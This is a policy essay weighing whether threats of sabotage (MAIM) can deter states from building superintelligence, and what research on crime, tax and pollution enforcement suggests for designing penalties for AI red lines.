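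Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to the AI race itself and say MAIM offers ways to reduce it. They also expect rivals to have enough time to react, because they think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

So far, the evidence on how fast AI progress is moving favors sabotage threats more than the evidence on how visible that progress is to rivals. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic is a large change, but far from the takeoff within days that Arnold considers possible. However, METR's estimate had a wide range even with the company's cooperation.

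Their claim that the problem comes from the race alone is harder to accept, because a government that expects sabotage once it appears close to superintelligence has a new reason to hide its progress. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and calls this rational for a state that wants to avoid an attack. Inspections could remove some of the uncertainty, but a state will welcome inspectors only if what they see makes sabotage less likely. A lab far from superintelligence might benefit from letting them in, but one that is nearly there has good reason to keep them out.

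### Slowing a project without stopping it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can deny superintelligence to a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could restore an earlier saved version. He points out that even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread among many sites and operators. He expects sabotage to delay a project and make it more expensive, which may not matter much to a state that expects the project to bring it world domination.

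To illustrate when a delay would matter, suppose the leader in a race needs 12 more months to reach a decisive system and the follower needs 18.

| | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| Only the leader suffers sabotage, and its work takes 50% longer | month 18 | month 18 | none |
| Both suffer sabotage, and all work takes 50% longer | month 18 | month 27 | 9 months |
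| Both lose six months | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |

A threat of sabotage could deter the leader if the follower can do more damage than it receives. If both sides slow each other equally, the leader still wins, and by a wider margin if sabotage slows all work in proportion. The delay gives the follower six months to negotiate or steal the leader's methods, but it gives the leader no reason to stop.

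Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They hope it can delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable form of deterrence. They also think AI projects are very vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

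These points support sabotage as a way to buy time, but they don't answer most of Abecassis's objection to it as a deterrent. A state that is ahead and determined to stay there would accept a delay as one more difficulty of the project. Blocking the chip supply is different because the enforcer can keep doing it, but its effect builds slowly, and a state with a large stock of chips could finish its project before the shortage stops it.

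In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon's commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the strikes knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline. A state much weaker than China or the United States can therefore do serious damage to a data center. But these sites were close to Iran, and the United States had already attacked it, so Iran did not have to weigh the danger of starting a war. Iran was also not responding to a forbidden AI project, so the strikes are not evidence that the prospect of such an attack deters anyone from training a model.

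They also provide little evidence about whether strikes could stop a national AI program. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The number of targets an enforcer would need to hit depends on how concentrated the forbidden work is. A training run at a single site is much more vulnerable to strikes than a whole country's capacity to do AI research.

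### What players do in exercises

Abecassis also reports on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which people act out a race to advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both AI projects continued more slowly. He had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

This is weak evidence, and Abecassis calls the sample limited. He does not say how many games he saw or how often the pattern occurred. Games also cannot be used to measure how much damage sabotage does, because the organizers and players assume the answer, including how quickly a lab recovers.

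The players' choices are somewhat more informative. They readily turned to sabotage, and they kept going after the other side had sabotaged them. But these games do not test MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, with stated concerns, open warnings and continuing talks. Players may also be quicker to order a cyberattack than officials who would have to live with the consequences.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first state to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. If real officials reacted in the same way, their threats of sabotage would be more believable, but they would have less chance to discover that an alarm was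 false.

### What the violator still has to lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state from developing AI. The state would lose its program by stopping, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well keep trying. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

This makes *L*, the violator's loss compared with complying, close to zero in the deterrence condition. The objection holds for a ban on the whole program but is too strong for a ban on one part of it. Suppose a state's ordinary AI program is worth 100, and using it for fully automated research would add 300 if nobody interfered. The state spends 20 preparing the forbidden work and loses that 20 if the enforcer stops it.

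| What the enforcer forbids | What the sabotage destroys | Gain from violating | Loss if sabotage succeeds | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research only | The forbidden project | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| Automated research only | The forbidden project and the ordinary program | 300 | 120 | 71% |
| All advanced AI | The whole program | 400 | 20 | 95% |

An enforcer with a 90% chance of noticing the project, a 90% chance of then acting and a 90% chance of then succeeding would have a 73% overall chance of stopping it, just enough for the middle row. The other two rows would require about 98% at every step, which no intelligence service could guarantee.

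Hendrycks and Khoja make one convincing reply to Rehman and colleagues, which is that states should threaten sabotage only over especially risky methods such as automated research. A rival could then keep developing AI in other ways, so it would have something to lose by using those methods. Hendrycks and Khoja's other replies concern what happens if the rival races anyway. Protecting its project would use up resources it needs for research, and refusing talks and inspections would show its intentions, which would make tougher measures easier to justify. Both may be true, but they only explain why a threat that fails to deter could still be useful.

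The middle row also has a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, to reduce the risk of attacks on data centers that only run consumer services. Narrow sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it leaves the violator's ordinary program intact and puts the state back in the first row. Wide sabotage deters better because it takes down services that companies and hospitals may rely on, which also gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

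A low cap on chips moves a state toward the bottom row if the cap effectively ends advanced AI. Its advantage is that the enforcer can seize the extra chips while the violator has gained very little, as in the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose. A threat of last-minute sabotage would be a poor way to defend such a cap.

### Whether the victim can deter the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks, or may lack, most of the features that help nuclear deterrence work. A country can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who launched them, and can be nearly certain that its own retaliatory forces will survive and reach their targets. An AI project advances gradually and is only partly visible to rivals, an AI-enabled attack may be impossible to trace, and sabotage may fail.

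Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, which requires neither a surviving force for retaliation nor proof of who did what. A lab that expects sabotage has reason not to start a forbidden project, even if it would never learn who the saboteur was.

The reply succeeds on those two points, but it doesn't address what Wildeford and Delaney consider the biggest problem, which is that the victim may deter the saboteur. The United States indicated in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

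Whether an enforcer would carry out a threat of sabotage depends on how dangerous the rival's project looks. If an attempt has an even chance of stopping the project, the enforcer would weigh half the project's danger against the danger of starting a war.

| Chance that the project leads to domination | Highest acceptable chance of war, if war is as bad as domination | Highest acceptable chance of war, if war is twice as bad |
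|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% |

The enforcer will accept the most risk when the rival's project seems almost certain to succeed. By then, the enforcer has the least time left and may not get another chance if an attempt at sabotage fails. Earlier, the enforcer could try several times, but the danger is too uncertain to justify much risk, so early threats of severe sabotage are hard to believe.

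Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate defense. Governments might come to agree, but for now, as Wildeford and Delaney say, training a model is normal business and firing missiles at a data center is unacceptable. Existing law also provides little justification for sabotage, since countermeasures may not involve force and must respond to a wrongful act by the other side.

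Hendrycks and Khoja use the power grid as an example to defend vague red lines, but the same example weakens the case for threatening sabotage. If hints of nuclear retaliation have helped keep rivals from attacking the grid, a similar hint could protect American data centers. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and make its progress hard to judge. They admit that this is risky, but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

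### What the lower rungs can do

Because large attacks are hard to threaten, much depends on whether the milder measures deter by themselves.

| Measure | Effect on the project | What the target learns |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | None, unless stolen work narrows the gap | Little, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Some delay | Nothing, if it looks like a malfunction |
| Open cyberattack | Some delay | Who objects, and that they will act |
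| Physical attack on AI sites | Possibly a long delay | That the enforcer accepts a risk of war |
| Attacks on other targets | None directly | That the enforcer will widen the conflict |

Covert sabotage slows the project, but it is a poor warning. An engineer who finds a training run failing may blame a software error. Even if the lab suspects sabotage, it may not know which state was behind it or what that state wants it to stop doing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can attribute it, and that early escalation tells a rival it has crossed a line. These claims are hard to reconcile. Unattributed sabotage can deter if labs come to expect forbidden projects to fail, but escalation can send that message only if the rival knows who acted and why.

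An enforcer could get around this by privately telling the other government what it had done, so that the victim would get the message without having to respond to a public humiliation. The enforcer would probably lose its secret access, because the victim would look for the weakness and fix it. Giving up that access would make the signal more convincing, as in the earlier example of a suspended trade deal, because a bluffing state would be less willing to do it. But the victim would also be better protected against the next attempt.

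The milder forms of sabotage mostly delay a project and force repairs. They could deter a government that hopes for a modest advantage from automating its research, or one whose rival is close behind. They would not deter a government that expects to dominate the world unless it saw them as a sign of worse to come.

### An American report and a Chinese reaction

Much of the debate over MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead and China makes the threats. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considered the reverse for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government simulate a crisis to work out when and how it could block a Chinese AGI project.

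Stokes's options escalate in much the same order as MAIM's. The United States could sabotage the Chinese system through infiltrators or cyberattacks, with bombs and missiles as the last and most dangerous resort. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the judgment that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar finds this reasonable, given how many state-sponsored cyberattacks China has launched on critical American infrastructure. But crippling a project that a government considers vital would be a much bigger step than most of those attacks. The 2018 posture review suggests it could provoke large-scale retaliation, though nobody has tested either view.

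Stokes also said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is the problem Arnold raised, and it remains unsolved. CNAS adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, which would blur the difference between a state that is about to have it and one that already has it.

Stokes gives a weaker reason to attack than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Stokes does not think AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. If that is right, a rival would have time to respond after the first breakthrough. Stokes recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying anything, much like the restorative measures Iklé described.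 But theft would not reduce the danger of losing control of the system, since two states would then have it.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism". It presented the think tank's report as part of an American effort to contain China's technology, and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a threat. The commentary is not a statement of Chinese policy, nor is the report an American threat. Still, the commentary does not treat the strikes as something China could avoid by not pursuing a particular kind of AI research. A real threat would have to make that clear, or China would have no reason to comply.

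### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr would replace MAIM with his "Resilient Equilibrium." The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch its rivals closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI infrastructure and its society harder to disrupt, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

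Mazarr disagrees with MAIM's advice on protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because an AI project that nobody can stop would frighten everyone else. Mazarr thinks vulnerability is the greater danger. He argues that nuclear peace rested on forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of striking first permanent.

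Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how suddenly a decisive advantage could appear. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. He concedes that states might still act on a fear of sudden defeat, but sees little sign so far that Washington or Beijing thinks this way. If he is right, sabotage would never be worth the risk. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a well-protected lab could automate its research and pull so far ahead that any penalties its rivals could still impose would no longer matter to it.

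Making data centers harder to damage would also make red lines harder to enforce. A ban on automated research would then have to rely on sanctions, chip restrictions or the threat to resume a race. Hiding and dispersing chips would make a cap on them harder to verify. Governments could avoid part of this problem by protecting their data centers without hiding them, which would make an attack less tempting and still let inspectors count the chips.

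## How enforcement design shapes what actors expect

An enforcer that cannot credibly threaten to attack a protected data center can still use fines, sanctions and chip restrictions. Laws and trade interests usually limit how severe these measures can be, but the enforcer can choose whom to inspect, whom to punish first and what to announce. These choices matter because actors respond to the risk they perceive, and they learn about it largely from what the enforcer does. Most of the research on this is about crime, tax and pollution enforcement.

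### How actors learn the risk

*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2007) used two surveys that followed young people over several years and asked how likely they thought an arrest was. Young men who committed crimes and avoided arrest lowered their estimates, and those who were arrested raised them. Their estimates did not respond to the experiences of random other people or to neighborhood conditions. A 2003 version also reported that a sibling's crimes and arrests affected a person's estimates much as their own did, and that people committed less crime after an arrest. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) estimated that being arrested for a crime raises the perceived risk of arrest by 6.3% compared with getting away with it.

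The more experience an estimate is based on, the less one event changes it. Suppose two actors each expect the enforcer to catch 30% of violations. One bases this on 20 earlier violations, of which the enforcer caught six. The other has almost no evidence, so its estimate has only the weight of two earlier violations. Each actor updates its estimate by adding new catches and new violations to its running count.

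| | Estimate based on 20 violations | Estimate with the weight of two |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 30% |
| After the enforcer catches one violation | 33% | 53% |
| After one violation goes unnoticed | 29% | 20% |
| After five go unnoticed | 24% | 9% |

An actor that could gain 100 from a violation or lose 200 will comply only if it expects at least a 33% chance of a timely response. If the actor is inexperienced, a single violation would move its estimate well above that level if it were caught, or well below if it escaped. AI companies and governments are inexperienced for now.

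Companies also learn from fines imposed on others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. State or federal regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000. A fine reduced the chance of a violation at mills throughout the state by about 64% in the first year and about 27% in the second. The mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than the others. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

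These estimates rest on only 24 fines and do not come from an experiment. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways. But a simple comparison of violation rates in years after a fine and in other years gave a similar figure, 62%. The mills also had reason to watch each other, because the same regulator could fine any of them, whereas Lochner's young men probably never heard about most arrests of strangers.

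*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish experiment on what taxpayers learn from audits and from announcements. In a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, auditors thoroughly checked a random half and left the rest unaudited. The next year, the researchers sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. People audited the year before declared more income. The letters also raised declared income, and the threat of a certain audit raised it more.

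The audits also showed that taxpayers could hide little of the income that someone else reported. An earlier version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put evasion at 0.3% for income that employers, banks and others report to the tax office, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Others reported about 95% of all income, which implies overall evasion of about 2%. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that evasion is low in advanced economies more because of this reporting than because taxpayers are honest. For an AI red line, the equivalent reporters would be chip makers and cloud companies, which know how much computing power a lab buys.

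### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula the chance of a penalty and its size are interchangeable, but studies of crime generally find that the chance matters more. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which restates an influential 2013 review, concludes more narrowly that the chance of getting caught deters people and the severity of the punishment adds little.

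Nagin bases the second half of this mainly on five studies:

- Harsher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on them.
- In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably at 18, when much tougher adult courts take over.
- A national survey found that young men who reached the adult age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.
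- California's "three strikes" law cut arrests by about 20% among people with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented.
- The threat of a short, nearly certain spell in jail made people pay overdue court fines.

Evidence on how the risk of getting caught affects crime comes largely from policing. When German occupiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on officers being in sight, rose much less. In a randomized trial in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at high-crime locations, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%.

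Nagin suggests this is partly because an arrest already brings shame, anger from family and loss of standing, whatever the court decides. Longer sentences also have diminishing returns, since someone not put off by 10 years in prison is unlikely to be put off by 15. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of the 2013 review, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". But Nagin stresses that catching offenders must lead to something unpleasant, and the mills ignored notices that carried no fine. The studies also measure the effect of adding to penalties that were already severe, so they do not show that detection can make up for a fine far below the gain from a violation.

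The mills fit the same pattern. A 1% larger fine lowered the chance of a violation by about 0.11%, so doubling the fine would have cut violations by about 7%, much less than imposing a fine at all did.

Nagin also distinguishes police who catch offenders after a crime from "sentinels," whose presence prevents crimes. He thinks most deterrence comes from sentinels. An inspector who lives beside a data center is a sentinel, while an investigator who reconstructs a training run months later is not. Enforcers cannot judge sentinels by the violations they uncover, because prevented violations leave nothing to find.

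If certainty and speed matter most, short, immediate penalties should deter violations better than long, occasional ones. Hawaii tested this with people on probation. Under ordinary supervision in Honolulu, a probationer could break the rules many times and then go to prison for years. In HOPE, a program Judge Steven Alm started in 2004, the judge warned probationers that every violation would mean jail at once, usually for a few days, and staff tested them for drugs at random. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman ran a randomized trial of HOPE with 493 probationers.

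| After one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Share of drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| Average days of prison sentence | 138 | 267 |

The US government then funded a randomized replication with more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that the program did not significantly reduce arrests overall, although the sites had carried it out reasonably faithfully. Ordinary probation may have been laxer in Honolulu than at the four sites, leaving more room for improvement in Honolulu. Alm's personal authority may also have mattered. The replication is a reason not to expect swift, certain penalties to work wherever an enforcer copies them.

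### Inspecting past violators more closely

According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and a company it does pursue can expect a penalty much smaller than the cost of complying. Yet companies comply a significant part of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation. If the regulator inspects past violators more often, a company that is caught faces closer scrutiny as well as a fine.

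Cason and Gangadharan (2006) turned the model into a game in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the game, complying with a rule costs a company 200 a month, and the regulator sorts companies into two groups.

| | Lightly inspected group | Closely inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each month | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
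| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Other consequence of an inspection | A violator moves to the closely inspected group | A company that complies returns to the lightly inspected group 90% of the time |

The expected fine is below the 200 cost of complying in both groups, so a company that considered only the current month would always violate. But a company in the closely inspected group has a 45% chance (50% × 90%) of leaving it if it complies. Suppose the company gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before. Being in the lightly inspected group is then worth about 277 more than being in the closely inspected one, so the chance of moving back next month is worth about 112 today. That is more than the extra 50 it spends by complying, so it complies until the regulator moves it back to the lightly inspected group.

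Harrington calls this effect leverage. In the closely inspected group, the company would comply at any cost up to about 350, more than twice the expected fine. That limit depends heavily on the chance of release, and would fall to about 170 if only one in ten clean inspections led back to the other group.

Under this scheme, the company violates again once it returns to the lightly inspected group. Over time it complies in 31% of months, and the regulator inspects it in 29%. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, with a fine of 300, the expected fine would be 88 and the company would never comply. Full compliance under even inspection would require an inspection in two out of three months.

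Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's leverage model on 114 students. In the closely inspected group, the model predicts no violations when release to the lightly inspected group is likely and constant violations when it is unlikely. The students violated 37% of the time when release was likely and 49% when it was unlikely. In the lightly inspected group, they violated in more than 85% of cases, close to the prediction. The prospect of release reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicts.

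Real plants provide stronger evidence. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA labels serious or repeat offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas refinery that received this label after a leak in 2011. Its fine for another minor release in 2012 was double what it would have been without the label. It lost the label in 2013, after investing twice in pollution controls.

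Blundell and colleagues (2020) used seven years of data on nearly all plants in the most polluting industries to estimate what fines, inspections and the high-priority violator label cost each plant, then simulated a system without escalation. In the simulation, pollution damage was 164% higher when total fines stayed the same, and fines had to rise by 519% to hold pollution steady. These figures depend on the model, because no regulator actually removed escalation.

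*Regulatory dealing* explains Harrington's puzzle differently, with a regulator that tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that leverage may disappear if companies differ and the regulator doesn't know each one's compliance costs. One version of Harrington's scheme adds a third group for habitual offenders, which companies can never leave. This deters much better when inspections are accurate, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant company for a violator, every company eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect them all every month.

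An enforcer's records mostly contain violations from the places where it chose to look, so it also has to use them carefully. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) show in *Dynamic Monitoring* that past data are worthless to a regulator that uses them only to decide where an inspection is worthwhile today. A regulator that also inspects to learn keeps inspecting even when it is unlikely to catch a violation, which reduces violations. The motive to learn therefore partly substitutes for a commitment to keep inspecting.

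### Concentrating scarce punishment

Sometimes a regulator can detect violations but can punish only a few of them, because cases take staff and court time. Suppose ten companies each gain 20 a month from a banned use of AI, and the regulator can punish two companies a month, with a penalty of 50.

| Companies violating | Chance of punishment for each | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
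| 8 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 40% | 20 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 or fewer | 100% | 50 |

If all ten actors violate, each one's expected penalty is half the gain, so they all continue. If none do, anyone who starts is certain to face a penalty of 50, so nobody starts. The same regulator with the same budget can face either situation, depending on how many actors are already violating.

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) studies how to move such a system from widespread violation to compliance. One way is to increase enforcement capacity temporarily. If the regulator could punish five companies a month, each of the ten would face an expected penalty of 25, and all would stop. Its capacity could then return to two a month without violations resuming. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains that a regulator with no extra capacity can get the same result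 by focusing on a few offenders at a time.

In the example, the regulator would announce that it will punish violators among companies A to D first. Even if all four violated, each would face a 50% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 25, so they would comply. Both punishments would then be available for companies E to H, and after them for the last two. If every company believes the announcement, the regulator never punishes anyone.

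Concentrating enforcement makes up for limited capacity to punish, but not for limited detection. If the regulator detected only 30% of violations, the expected penalty could not exceed 15, even if only one actor committed a violation.

The nearest field test is a kind of policing that began in Boston with Operation Ceasefire. Police called gang members to meetings and warned that they would answer any serious violence with every available legal measure against the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of these programs, emphasizes this direct communication and quotes an older description of the deterrent threat as "a form of advertising". Nagin notes that other cities copied the approach with varied results, and that later assessments of one celebrated program in High Point, North Carolina, were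 far more modest than the early ones. Because these programs combine many measures, evaluators also struggle to tell which ones worked.

### What remains after a crackdown

A crackdown is a temporary period of intense enforcement, often announced in advance. It can leave residual deterrence, meaning people keep offending less for a while after it ends. In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns and found an initial deterrent effect in 15. In most of the long ones, the effect began to fade before the crackdown ended. Sherman therefore suggested short crackdowns that move from target to target.

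Suppose companies normally expect a 20% chance of a penalty, expect 50% during a crackdown, and comply only when they expect at least 33%. After a one-month crackdown, their estimate moves a quarter of the way back toward 20% each month, to 43%, 37% and then just under 33%. The crackdown therefore deters violations for about three months, including the month it runs, so a regulator with enough staff for one industry at a time could keep three industries compliant by rotating among them.

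But the companies in this example overestimate the risk. With a crackdown in one month out of three, the true average is 30%, which is too low to deter them. If they knew when the next crackdown was due, they could violate in the other two months, when the risk is only 20%. The extra deterrence comes from companies taking time to notice that the risk has fallen, so it would be weaker for careful actors than for careless ones.

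People can quickly learn to evade inspections. When the government of Chile wanted to stop vendors from selling illegal fish, researchers varied the inspections at random and sent mystery shoppers to see what was on sale. According to *Slippery Fish* (2021), inspections worked less well when they were predictable or very frequent, because vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A campaign aimed at consumers was almost as cost-effective as the inspections and needed no complicated monitoring.

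### Companies that redesign a violation

Some companies respond to a penalty by changing the violation just enough that the regulator has to discover it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this behavior. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the company decides whether to cause harm. If the regulator catches and sanctions it, the company can pay to redesign its conduct and continue. When sanctions are capped, the model has three equilibria: the company complies fully, causes harm but stops once the regulator recognizes it, or redesigns repeatedly.

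A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the three responses arise. A company earns 10 a month from a forbidden product. Each month there is some chance that the regulator recognizes the current version and imposes a fine of 30, the legal maximum. A redesign costs 20. If the monthly chance is 10%, a version lasts ten months on average and earns 100, which covers the fine and the next redesign, so the company keeps going. A version that earns between 30 and 50 is worth launching once but not replacing, and one that earns less than 30 is not worth launching.

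| Monthly chance of recognition | Average earnings per version | What the company does | Months of harm in the first year | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | Redesigns every time | 12 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 100 | Redesigns every time | 12 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 67 | Redesigns every time | 12 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 40 | Stops after the first fine | about 4 | at most 1 |
| 40% | 25 | Complies | 0 | 0 |

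When the regulator raises the chance of detection from 5% to 15%, it handles three times as many cases and the harm does not change. The company stops redesigning only when the chance exceeds 20%. An agency that improved its monitoring in steps might conclude from the first ones that monitoring doesn't work, and give up just short of the threshold. The harm stays the same at 15% because the fine is capped. A fine of 67 would have been enough to make the company comply.

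If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from 20 to 5, the company would keep redesigning until the monthly chance reached about 29%, so a regulator at 25% would lose the progress it had made. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* points to the same contest in phishing, robocalls and investment scams. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognizing it as a known offense in a new form, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn the new forms.

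Jin and colleagues add that people with limited time have to review what an AI monitor flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are in violation, the monitor flags 80% of those and 5% of the legal ones, and staff can review 40 flags a month. They would receive about 88 flags, review 40, and find about 18 violations. If the monitor flagged every violation, they would find about 21. If it still flagged 80% of violations but only 1% of legal products, they would find about 32.

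The model fits bans on AI uses well because the maker of a banned app can relaunch it under another name with a different AI model. It also fits capability lines when a lab can reach the same result by another route, such as reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. However, an enforcer of a capability line cannot safely let the first version run while learning to recognize it.

### Which designs suit a few large actors

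Targeted inspection and concentrated punishment help a small staff police many violators. The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent could need these methods, because many small companies can build such systems. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so an enforcer would gain little from sorting them into groups and could keep inspectors at all of them. Harrington's scheme also lets companies break the rules most of the time. A regulator might accept that for emotion recognition at work, but a lab may need to automate its research only once to gain a lasting lead.

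Concentrating enforcement on one actor at a time could still help when there are only a few actors, if punishment is scarce because it hurts the enforcer. For example, a government that could bear to suspend one major AI company's license, but not three, could announce which company it would suspend first. Competition makes this harder than in Kleiman's setting, where a violator who stops loses only its own gain. An AI company that stops while its rivals continue may also fall behind them, which increases the gain from violating and makes it harder to get the first company to comply.

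Swift and certain penalties like Hawaii's need offenses that recur often enough for people to learn from the consequences. A company that violates a red line on AI use every day could learn this way, but a government that launches one forbidden project could not. Residual deterrence would also be weak against a government whose intelligence service could tell when monitoring had slackened.

The evidence on the certainty of getting caught comes mostly from individuals, and it applies less well the more an actor resembles a state. A company caught crossing a red line may lose customers and staff even if the fine is small, much as an arrest brings shame before any sentence. But Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect on a government. Applying the evidence to companies is also difficult, because the people who make the decisions may not bear the penalty. ProMarket, a site on competition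 and corporate power, notes that when responsibility is spread across a corporation, investigators often cannot identify anyone to hold accountable. Shareholders then bear the fine, and an executive may see little personal risk even if the company is likely to get caught.

A government can also withdraw from an AI agreement, and some companies can keep products out of markets with strict rules. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions*, point out that when actors can abstain from a regime, a policymaker cannot rely on more certain sanctions to make up for less severe ones, or the reverse. Inspections frequent enough to deter a member from breaking the rules might also lead it to quit.

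AI companies would probably learn from each other's penalties too, perhaps more than the mills did. There are few of them and they follow each other closely, so they would all hear about a single fine. They would also all notice if the enforcer knew about a violation and ignored it. States can infer less from a sanction on another state, because a government that punishes a weak rival may spare an ally or a major trading partner.

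The Danish finding on third-party reporting depends least on the number of actors. A bank's report limits what one taxpayer can hide, however many others there are, and a chip maker's sales records would do the same for a lab or a state that buys its chips abroad. A state that makes its own chips could tell its manufacturers to misreport, leaving the enforcer to rely on what it can observe itself. The problem is milder with companies, but a cloud provider that owns a stake in the lab it supplies still has a reason to overlook a violation. An enforcer would therefore want reports from the chip maker as well, and a penalty for the provider if the two did not match.

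## Penalties for AI violations so far

Governments have barely begun to try these designs on AI. By early December 2026, they had investigated several violations of AI rules and prosecuted people for smuggling chips, but there was no public record of a fine under the EU's bans on certain AI practices.

| Line | How violations came to light | Response by early December 2026 | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
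| EU bans on certain AI practices | Open websites and apps | Requests for information | Little so far |
| National laws against sexual images made without consent (Grok) | The images appeared in public | Two national bans, several investigations | Restrictions, country by country |
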